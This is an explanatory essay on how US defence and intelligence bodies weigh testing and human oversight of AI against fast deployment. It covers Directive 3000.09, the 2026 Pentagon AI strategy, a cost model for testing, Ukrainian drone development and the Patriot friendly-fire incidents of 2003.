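# What makes militaries, intelligence agencies and defence contractors test and supervise their AI, or deploy it quickly instead

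## Who deploys AI in defence and intelligence, and what testing and oversight mean there

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence to guide weapons, find targets, search intercepted messages and draft memos. Before using a system, they have to decide how long to test it and how closely people should supervise it afterwards. Skipping tests gets the system to its users sooner, but with any faults the tests would have caught. These organisations choose differently partly because a fault or a delay doesn't harm them all equally. Most of the public evidence about their choices comes from the United States, and other countries may well behave differently.

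### Deployers and suppliers

A deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system, as distinct from the company that built it. Armed forces deploy the widest range of systems. The most contentious are autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. These weapons predate the current enthusiasm for AI. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, gives as an arguable example the Israeli Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radars by itself. More recently, in February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a munition that loiters in the air until it finds a target and can reportedly choose and strike targets with no radio link to an operator. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War) is planning a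 command for autonomous systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed this Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for it.

Much military AI does not itself fire weapons. Decision-support systems recommend, rank or summarise, and leave the formal decision to a person. For example, targeting software can pick out likely missile launchers in satellite pictures and rank them for an officer. Office assistants are further from the battlefield and have far more users. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots, began with Google's Gemini. On 1 September 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described its expansion to two more companies' models in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access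 to ChatGPT*. Later that month, Graham (2026) reported the platform's weekly use in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

Intelligence agencies gather and interpret information that other people act on. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, wants AI to help its analysts sift through data that now takes them days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Deputy Director Michael Ellis of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, and it has used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Over the next few years, Ellis plans to introduce software that drafts key judgments, checks drafts against the agency's standards and flags trends for a human analyst, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

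Contractors supply most of this AI. Some, like Anduril and AeroVironment, make drones. Others, like OpenAI and Google, make general-purpose models that they also sell to the public. Unlike most defence suppliers, the model makers keep altering the product after delivery and write usage policies that limit what customers may do with it. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then designated its products a supply-chain risk, which the company has challenged in court.

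### The stages of testing

Test and evaluation means checking whether a system works, how it fails and whether it meets its requirements, before and after it enters use. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, sets out who does what in testing American weapons.

Contractors and government testers first run developmental testing, which gives designers results while they can still change the design. The Pentagon's Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees it. Next comes operational testing, in which ordinary users try the system under realistic conditions before full production or deployment. Only the government runs this stage, through bodies such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force. Separate live-fire tests measure what a weapon can destroy and survive.

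The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sits above the services' testers. Congress created the office to oversee testing independently of the programmes under test, and by law it must approve the operational test plans of every major programme. Hegseth ordered staff cuts there in May 2025, but DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still describes the office's mission as "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations".

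Military AI needs to be tested twice because a program that recognises 95% of the tanks in its developer's photographs may do much worse at dusk, when the tanks are under camouflage nets, or when the operator is tired. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system may not match its performance in operations (CNAS, 2025). Developers may also tune a model to the test. To address this, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, requires separate sets of data. Developers train the model on one set, adjust it on another, and share a third with the government's testers so that both sides measure the same thing. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves, which has no examples in common with the others and must include conditions new to the model.

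The last stage is monitoring the system in use, for which the manual requires a plan and criteria that trigger new tests. Testers must be able to detect data drift, when inputs in the field come to differ from the data the model learned from. They must also support ways to return to an earlier version if performance drops.

The government also runs a different sort of test on commercial frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, examines models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified settings under voluntary agreements, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) describes the NSA's key role in a newer voluntary programme. CAISI evaluates a model's capabilities and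 the risks it poses to national security, so somebody still has to test whether the model does a particular job well enough for a particular military unit.

### Why a generative model is harder to test

If testers measure a missile's accuracy at 10 and 20 kilometres, they can use physics to estimate its accuracy at 15 without firing another. Machine learning has no comparable theory, as a page from the Department of Defense's research and engineering office explains, so testers have little basis for estimating how a system will perform between the cases they have tried. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls traditional comprehensive testing "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Its reasons include that outputs are unpredictable, that a small change in input can produce a large change in output,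 and that a model may have billions of parameters with no plain meaning.

Frequent updates make testing harder because a test result applies only to the version tested. If a company changes its model every month and a full round of testing takes three months, the deployer can use either an older version that has been fully tested or a newer one that hasn't. Automated tests reduce this delay because testers can rerun the same questions on each new version overnight, but they catch only the failures that someone thought to test for.

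Generative models, which produce text or images, are harder to score than classifiers. When a classifier labels a vehicle as a tank, the label is either right or wrong. But two summaries of the same intelligence report can both read well even if one leaves out the most important point, and only someone who knows the subject would notice.

The Department of Defense manual of December 2024 excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures mature, and the guidebook of February 2025 leaves generative AI to later editions. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Meanwhile, chatbots went into service. ChatGPT joined the list of tools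 for unclassified work after "months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Security testing mainly checks whether a system leaks data or lets intruders in, whereas an operational test would measure how often the answers are wrong and whether users notice.

### Human oversight under Directive 3000.09

Human oversight means that a person has the power, time and information to check, correct or stop what an AI system does or recommends. The main rule for American weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to revise it. The directive's purpose, according to the department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could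 lead to unintended engagements. These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack.

The directive classifies weapons by who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects them itself, and counts as "operator-supervised" if a person can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The classification depends on how a weapon is used as well as what its hardware can do. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission alone, as Just Security notes, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target, which would make it semi-autonomous.

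All these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to decide, while the planners of a strike on a building may have days. The phrase does not require a person to approve each shot, and it leaves outsiders no clear way to show that a given level of judgment was too low. A Senate committee has proposed to spell out the standard in law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

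Autonomous weapons also need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages, joined by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering at the first and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment at the second. Before development, they verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and will stop or request operator input if it can't. Before fielding, they want trained operators, a monitoring regime, a completed legal review, evidence from tests under realistic conditions, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission or intended targets requires a new review.

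Several classes of weapon are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles. The directive still requires realistic developmental and operational tests of both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures, and further tests when the software changes. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The department can allow this because the directive is a non-statutory requirement, meaning a rule made by the department rather than by law.

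The directive's exclusions matter at least as much for AI as what it covers. It does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or anything that is not a weapon system. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, said that other policies already governed cyber systems, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*. The directive's coverage of decision support is less clear. Software inside a weapon that cues targets to its operator is covered, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes it. A separate program in a headquarters that produces a ranked list of targets appears not to be covered, although an officer may send aircraft against every target on the list. The directive does not apply to the CIA's tools, because it binds only the Pentagon,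 or to the NSA's software for sorting intercepts, because that software is not a weapon.

In decision support, a person always makes the formal decision, so oversight depends on how carefully that person checks the AI's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns of this bias among intelligence analysts, who may give AI-written assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative.

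### Who pays for which mistake

A false positive is a flag on something that is not a target or threat, and a miss is a real target or threat that the software fails to flag. Testers measure these errors with two ratios: precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of real targets that are flagged. Suppose software flags 100 vehicles as missile launchers, 90 of them are launchers, and the area holds 120 launchers in all. Its precision is 90%, with 10 false positives, and its recall is 75% (90 out of 120), with 30 misses. Operators can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If they set the software to flag only the clearest cases, false positives fall and misses rise.

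Where to set that balance and how long to spend measuring it depend on who gets hurt. The entries below are inferences from each organisation's position, not measurements.

| Organisation | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a miss | Cost of a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Civilians or friendly troops under fire; the commander answers for it | The force's own troops and the people they protect | Troops who fight without the system |
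| Intelligence agencies | People under wrongful suspicion; leaders who act on a false warning; the agency's credibility | The public and the forces that got no warning; the agency, if an inquiry follows | Analysts with a backlog; leaders who get reports late |
| Contractors and AI companies | Mostly people outside the firm; the firm risks its reputation and the next contract | Mostly the customer's personnel; the firm risks the next contract | The firm itself, through late payment or a sale lost to a rival; the customer too |

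Contractors stand out because delays affect them directly, while the harm from errors reaches them mostly indirectly. In intelligence agencies, the harm from an error can stay hidden for years, since nobody may learn that an assessment was wrong. The harm from delay is easier to see. "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech," CIA Director John Ratcliffe said in 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*.

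### The test-or-field calculation

A little arithmetic makes the choice explicit. Let *p* be the chance that a new system has a serious flaw, and *L* the loss that the flaw will cause. Fielding the system today then costs *p* × *L* on average. Testing removes a share *r* of that risk and leaves the rest, but it takes *T* months, and each month of delay costs *D*. Testing is the cheaper course if

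*p* × *L* > (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L* + *T* × *D*

which simplifies to

***r* × *p* × *L* > *T* × *D***

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, which would cause a loss of 100. Tests would remove three quarters of the risk, but they take three months and cost 4 a month. The left side is 0.75 × 0.20 × 100 = 15 and the right side is 3 × 4 = 12, so testing is worthwhile. If the tests took four months, the right side would be 16, and the deployer would do better to field the system at once.

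The numbers are illustrative, and in practice a deployer has to guess at all five. The formula also treats testing and fielding as alternatives, although a deployer can give a system to one unit first and keep testing it. And *T* should include only the delay that testing itself causes. GAO found in 2025 that the Pentagon expected its major weapons programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Programme officials often blame delays on problems that came up in testing, but the auditors say tests usually expose trouble that began with optimistic plans. The flaw causes the months of repair, and most of them would come later anyway, with the system already in soldiers' hands.

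The Pentagon accepts a trade of this kind in Directive 3000.09, which defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A weapon that never fired would carry the lowest risk, but it would not meet those objectives.

People disagree about the values of the terms in this inequality for defence AI. Those who see delay as the greater danger put *D* high, because an adversary can use the same months to get ahead. Others hold that armed forces have their own reasons to test, because *p* is high for new technology and much of *L* falls on the force's own troops and missions. A more pessimistic view is that competition makes deployers overestimate *D*, while much of *L* falls on people whose losses they never have to count.

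## The case that delay is the greater danger

The Pentagon's current leaders think *D*, the harm from each month of delay, is large enough to justify deploying AI quickly in most cases. Hegseth put their position in writing on 9 January 2026 in the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a six-page memo to commanders and senior officials. He wrote that military AI is a race and "therefore speed wins", and told the Pentagon to treat "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. He did not define alignment, but AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. He therefore appears to have told officials to field systems that they know will sometimes act in ways people did not intend.

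### What the January 2026 strategy ordered

Hegseth's most specific order concerned commercial models. The Chief Digital and AI Office, the Pentagon's central AI office, must arrange with suppliers for their latest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. Buyers must treat this as a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that can't keep up may lose the sale. The strategy also calls for "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. The 30-day rule leaves little time for testing. If a full round of tests takes three months, testers would have to cut it to fit within one month, which must also cover security checks and installation.

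Hegseth also listed "blockers" that officials must eliminate, including test and evaluation, data-sharing rules, contracting, hiring and authorisations to operate (the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network). The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering had to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which may waive non-statutory requirements and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. The same under secretary oversees developmental testing, so one official is responsible both for early tests and for removing tests that slow a project down.

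The board can't waive a law, so the operational test office must still approve test plans for major programmes. Congress added duties specific to AI in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, including a duty to set up a steering committee of senior officials to make policy on evaluating it, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*. But the department itself wrote the detailed instructions for testing AI, such as the requirement for separate data sets in the manual of December 2024, and nothing in the strategy stops the board from waiving them.

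In a speech at SpaceX the same month, Hegseth said that barriers such as testing were "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Under a September memo, officials who review requests for defences against drones must now count any delay as an operational risk, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*. This gives reviewers a reason to worry about delay as well as failure. Otherwise, superiors are likely to blame someone who approved a weapon that failed, and much less likely to notice someone who held up a weapon that would have worked. The memo would also cut security approvals from months to days or weeks, but only for systems that have already passed testing.

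### Speed and assurance in Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that people in the White House increasingly believed the security agencies were moving too slowly. Under one of the memorandum's four "pillars", adoption, agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make frontier models broadly available "without delay". Under another, assurance, they must ensure that all AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", using "rigorous" measures that include testing. The White House defined these words quite strictly. A robust system keeps up its performance outside the conditions its designers intended, and a controllable one lets people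 monitor its results and correct it.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the memorandum as assuming that speed and safety can run in parallel, so an agency can deploy a system before its tests finish. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, similarly sees speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off" in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. This approach works only if someone tests the system while its use spreads.

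Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, doubt that anybody will be. They complain that the memorandum neither identifies an office responsible for assurance nor directs any funding to it. They are right about the money. A planned AI test range, for example, is "subject to the availability of appropriations", which means that Congress has to pay for it first. On the question of who does the work, they go a little too far. The order for standard test methods names the officials who must submit them, and the White House asked the same officials for a joint strategy on assurance. It did not specify who must run the tests on a particular system, or who can refuse to pass it. (Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the one-month deadline for new models to the memorandum. That deadline comes from Hegseth's strategy.)

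Nguyen wants Congress to fund independent evaluation. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change in the memorandum but questions whether anyone trusts this White House to keep its promises of accountability. There are some grounds for that doubt, since the Pentagon office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, according to the GAO audit that Oliverio (2026) describes in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

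### Why waiting might cost more

Hegseth explained the reasoning behind these orders in a speech on 7 November 2025 (Rev's transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*). "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. Acquisition risk is the chance that the Pentagon buys something flawed or wastes its money, while operational risk is the chance that a mission fails or that troops die. He called an "85% solution" that troops have today "infinitely better" than an unachievable perfect one "endlessly undergoing testing".

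The moral force of this argument comes from the people fighting while a system is being tested. If a drone detector would save ten soldiers a month, a three-month trial leads to 30 avoidable deaths, even if the detector passes. Those deaths are easy to overlook. The army will investigate if a faulty detector gets a patrol killed, but it has no reason to investigate when a patrol dies because its detector was still at the test range.

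Hegseth also thinks the old procedures can't keep up with the threat. The Pentagon's process for approving joint requirements, which he cancelled in the same speech, often took more than 300 days to validate one document, and by then "the threat had changed". The accompanying acquisition memo blamed incentives that reward officials for meeting every specification at the expense of delivering on time, according to a summary by the Aerospace Corporation (2026), a non-profit research organisation. His remedy ties the pay of senior acquisition officials partly to delivery time, as Breaking Defense reported in *Hegseth presses defense execs to move faster* (2025). Many people outside the administration share this old complaint. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, cites "a litany of commissions and reports" that found the system too slow and bureaucratic.

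The old procedures seem to suit chatbots less well than tanks, because a chatbot keeps changing after its trials. The law firm Steptoe argues in *The Pentagon Is Overhauling the Defense Acquisitions Process* that approvals designed to ensure quality work poorly for technologies that developers constantly update. Kane and Chaudhry agree that "test now, deploy forever" is obsolete for generative AI, but they conclude that the Pentagon needs more capacity for testing.

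The last part of the argument is that using a system in the field tests it better than trials do. Operators facing a real enemy see how it jams or deceives the system, which testers have to imagine. Hegseth's strategy therefore calls for giving operators AI, collecting their feedback "within days not years" and sending out updates faster than the enemy can adapt.

Few people who hold this view want to skip every check. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the military was developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. To save time, the Army launched Project Gatekeeper on 23 October 2026. The project speeds up the security accreditation of software and will soon use frontier models to do some of the testing, according to Mitchell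 (2026), *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*. This shortens *T*, the time that testing takes, without giving up the test, so a cautious official would have little to object to if it works.

### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine offers the best evidence for this view, because its forces have been revising their drones under fire since 2022. In *Mapping the MilTech War*, Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) count eight phases in the development of aerial drones over four years, or a new phase about every six months. Many small attack drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, and both armies learned to jam that link. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect, appeared in 2024. In 2025 AI became the next answer to jamming, because it can steer a drone to its target after the pilot loses contact.

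Individual models can become outdated even faster. An undated article in Army Technology quotes an assessment that better countermeasures can make even the most elite drone obsolete within a few weeks. Ukraine's military describes battlefield technology as changing every few months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. Suppliers have to work at the same pace. A product can go from prototype to the front "within weeks", a phrase Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn quote in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. Ukraine has been approving two or three new models a day in 2026, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in an October issue of *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Russia prefers to mass-produce the most effective designs.

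A good revision can bring very large gains. Letting drones navigate by themselves as they approach a target raised the share of strikes that succeeded from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Units often needed only one or two drones per target, where they had previously needed eight or nine. The two sets of figures are consistent, since a unit needs an average of about eight drones per hit at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

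These numbers are somewhat uncertain. CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who have drones to sell, and "success" could mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target. AI-enhanced drones were also still rare. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, when the country built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. But even if the true improvement was half as large as reported, a commander would want it quickly.

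Developers keep improving their systems by training small models on small datasets, including battlefield footage, and retraining them as conditions change. CSIS found that this had helped extend the range at which drones recognise targets in combat from 300 metres to about a kilometre. It also found sensors that malfunctioned in bad weather and software that lost track of fast or camouflaged targets.

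Some failures from that period have since become much less common. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team from late 2024 to early 2025, became disillusioned because jamming defeated so many of its drones. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that AI guidance has largely solved that problem, in short-range drones from 2025 and in mid-range ones from 2026. Euromaidan Press' undated article *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* warned that AI drones couldn't yet hit moving trucks. Axe writes that mid-range drones with AI targeting have been striking Russian supply convoys relentlessly since the spring of 2026. Other faults have persisted. Fibre-optic drones are safe from jamming but reportedly still miss as much as 80% of the time, according to Army Technology.

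Russia has been learning as Ukraine's defences improve. Early in the summer of 2026, Ukraine was stopping only 50–60% of Russia's new jet-powered attack drones. A few months later, its General Staff reported a rate of 77.4%, according to Muchitsch (2026) in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*. Then, on 2 December, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Analysts suspect that Russia now flies some raids by day, when its drones are less effective, to train and calibrate such systems, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in a December issue of *Ukraine Drone Brief*. If an army stops for three months to test its defences, the drones it faces may have changed by the time it finishes.

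This is strong evidence that *D* can be high, but weaker evidence against testing. CSIS compared drones with and without AI navigation, and nobody has published a comparison of AI drones that went through trials with AI drones that skipped them. Ukraine also still has an approval process, even if it is a fast one. CSIS and Kostiuk and colleagues both found that people kept control of decisions to use lethal force, so Ukraine's experience is mostly with software that helps a drone reach a target a person has chosen.

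### When fielding wins

In the earlier example, the decision depends on whether *D* is above or below 5. With *D* at 4, the loss from three months of delay was 12, less than the 15 that testing was worth. If *D* is 6, the loss is 3 × 6 = 18, which is more than 15, so the deployer should field the system at once.

Learning through use can tip the balance even if *D* stays at 4. Suppose that users notice some flaws and get them fixed before they do their full damage, and let *u* be the share of the expected loss that this avoids. Fielding at once now costs (1 − *u*) × *p* × *L*. If users are equally good at catching whatever the testers missed, testing first costs (1 − *r*) × (1 − *u*) × *p* × *L* + *T* × *D*. Testing is then the cheaper course only if

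***r* × (1 − *u*) × *p* × *L* > *T* × *D***

In the example, the left side is 15 × (1 − *u*), which drops below 12 once *u* passes 0.2. It is therefore better to field the system now if users catch flaws early enough to avoid more than a fifth of the loss.

The case against delay is stronger still for systems with a short useful life. A three-month trial uses up half the life of a drone design that stays effective for six months, but the same trial takes less than 1% of a warship's 30 years of service. Hegseth has good reason to say that rules for one shouldn't govern the other, but by the same reasoning, the case for fielding small drones quickly is no reason to hurry a warship's combat software.

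### What learning from use requires

Supporters of speed tend to assume that *u* is high, and for a small attack drone it probably is. The pilot often sees on a screen that the drone has missed, the unit may have a recording, and the next drone can carry a correction. But an intelligence analyst who reads a summary with the key point missing sees nothing wrong. People can't learn from failures they don't notice, so in that case *u* is close to zero however many people use the system.

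Somebody also has to record the failures that people do notice. Hegseth ordered measurements of how fast systems reach users, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and made usage and mission impact the main basis for future funding. Errors could count under mission impact, but the strategy doesn't require anyone to report them. A chatbot that gave thousands of officers confident wrong answers would score very well on usage. Memorandum 11 has a similar gap. The White House defined "AI incident response", which includes detecting, analysing and recovering from malfunctions, but never used the term again in the public text. The classified annex may assign the job to someone.

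It also matters whether the damage from a failure can be undone. The Hornet, an American drone that Ukraine uses, costs less than $10,000 to make, so Ukraine can afford to lose one and learn from the failure. But Horowitz and colleagues mention a Ukrainian sea drone that recently exploded in a Romanian port after electronic warfare threw it off course. Engineers can correct the navigation software afterwards, but they can't undo the explosion. Hegseth contrasts acquisition risk with operational risk, but a flaw that the buyer accepts becomes an operational risk as soon as the system reaches the field. The danger of an "85% solution" depends largely on what the missing 15% is. Troops can manage more easily with a shorter range than they asked for than with software that confuses their own vehicles with the enemy's.

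Rushing a model into service within 30 days can also leave it unused. Kane and Chaudhry argue that if nobody has established how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and then work around it in the field.

My-side certainty about *D* is the other weak point, and here the difference between Ukraine and the Pentagon's office software is especially wide.

A Ukrainian unit can roughly estimate what it loses by waiting. If it launches 100 drones a month, then at the midpoints of the CSIS ranges it scores 15 hits without autonomous navigation and 75 with it, so each month of delay means 60 fewer hits. Hegseth's strategy contains no such estimate for any system. Delaying a new chatbot by a month loses only its improvement over the version staff already have, which might be large for a programmer and close to nothing for someone drafting memos.

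Waiving a test also saves only the time the test would have taken, and other things delay systems too. Hegseth said in January 2026 that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, would join GenAI.mil later that month. It joined on 31 August, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 drones ordered under the Pentagon's "drone dominance" programme had shipped. American industry was only beginning to expand its low-cost production at the time.

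## The case that armed forces have their own reasons to test

Some defence scholars expect armed forces to test weapons carefully even if nobody outside makes them, because soldiers have a lot to lose from a bad weapon and are often close to it when it fails. Hegseth's strategy, by contrast, treats testing mainly as an obstacle to getting weapons to soldiers.

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09, made this case to the podcaster Jordan Schneider in March 2026, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. "Nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries," he said. An unreliable or unsafe weapon by definition doesn't work well, so the commanders and operators whose lives depend on it have a strong incentive to make sure it is reliable and safe.

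### Why a military might be a demanding customer

Unreliable weapons can lose battles. If a missile hits a friendly aircraft, it kills allies and leaves one missile fewer for the enemy. Militaries have long paid extra to avoid failures. Paul Scharre of CNAS points out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that equipment that meets military specifications often withstands harsher conditions than its commercial equivalent, even if that makes it bigger, heavier or harder to use. He sees "strong bureaucratic and institutional imperatives" to field robust systems.

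Commanders also answer for what their weapons hit. The law of war requires them, with any weapon, to distinguish fighters from civilians and to keep the expected harm to civilians proportionate. A commander who can't predict what a weapon will attack can't make either judgment, and so has a reason to want test results. Schneider objected that this matters little if the Pentagon's leaders ignore the law. Horowitz replied that such leaders would be a reason to refuse all business with the Pentagon, not just business involving AI. His reply is a fair defence of autonomous weapons, but it gives less support to the argument from self-interest, because a commander who doesn't expect to answer for an unlawful strike has less reason to test.

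Militaries also like to keep control of their weapons, especially the most destructive ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) calls the fear that nobody can fully validate AI in critical systems "a key obstacle" to its adoption by the American military. Horowitz cites a study from 2020, well before the current push for speed. But he also foresees friction between cautious armed forces and governments that want them to adopt AI faster. That fits the events of 2026 quite well, since the main orders to hurry came from Hegseth and the White House.

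The services now repeat those orders, though they still ask for reliability. The Department of the Air Force (2026) tells its leaders to "dismantle barriers" to AI, and in the same strategy promises that every AI system will be "secure and resilient by design", with a fallback if it fails. Such a promise is easy to make, so what a service spends on testing would be better evidence.

Losses to one's own side can reverse the result of the earlier example. There, wartime raised *D* to 6, so three months of delay cost 18, while testing was worth only 15. Suppose the original *L* of 100 left out some of the harm to the force itself, such as the aircraft it would shoot down by mistake and the missions it could then no longer fly. If these losses raise *L* to 150, testing is worth

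0.75 × 0.20 × 150 = 22.5

and the deployer should test first, even in wartime. *D* would have to exceed 7.5 before fielding at once became the better course.

Learning through use could still make early deployment the better choice. That seems unlikely for an air-defence missile, because its crew may not discover that it mistakes friendly aircraft for enemy missiles until it has hit a friendly aircraft.

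### What distrust costs

An army can also lose the use of a working system if weak testing leads operators to avoid it, out of the distrust that Kane and Chaudhry describe. Horowitz uses the term "trust gaps" for periods when a technology is better than its users believe.

The same arithmetic applies to this loss, because a unit that leaves the system switched off loses its share of *D* each month. Suppose an army skips the three-month test, and a quarter of its units then refuse to use the system for a year. If *D* is 6, the army loses 12 × 6 × 0.25 = 18 through their refusal, the same as the 3 × 6 = 18 it would have lost by waiting for the test. The army has gained nothing by skipping the test, and the system still has its flaws.

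However, Horowitz expects that in early "hype periods" people will think a new technology is better than it is and stop looking for its errors. Trust gaps tend to come later, when the technology has improved faster than its reputation. Good tests help in both cases by telling operators how far to rely on the system. But a careless deployer loses operators' trust only if the operators learn about the failures, and the crews of the Army's Patriot missiles did not.

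### Patriot in 2003

Patriot batteries use radar to detect and track aircraft and missiles, and launch interceptors at them. The software is older, rule-based automation rather than machine learning, but its operators face a similar problem because they have to decide within seconds whether to trust its output.

About 60 American and allied Patriot batteries took part in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The official inquiry by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged their missile defence "a substantial success". They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, certainly stopping eight and probably the ninth. None of the nine did any damage. But the batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

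John Hawley, who studied Patriot crews for the Army Research Laboratory, reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that the software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting systems to the people who use them.) Two of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

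Patriot's recall was 100% (nine out of nine) and its precision was 82% (nine out of 11). Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down only roughly one in 20,000. But there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, and at that ratio even a tiny error rate produces a large share of wrong targets.

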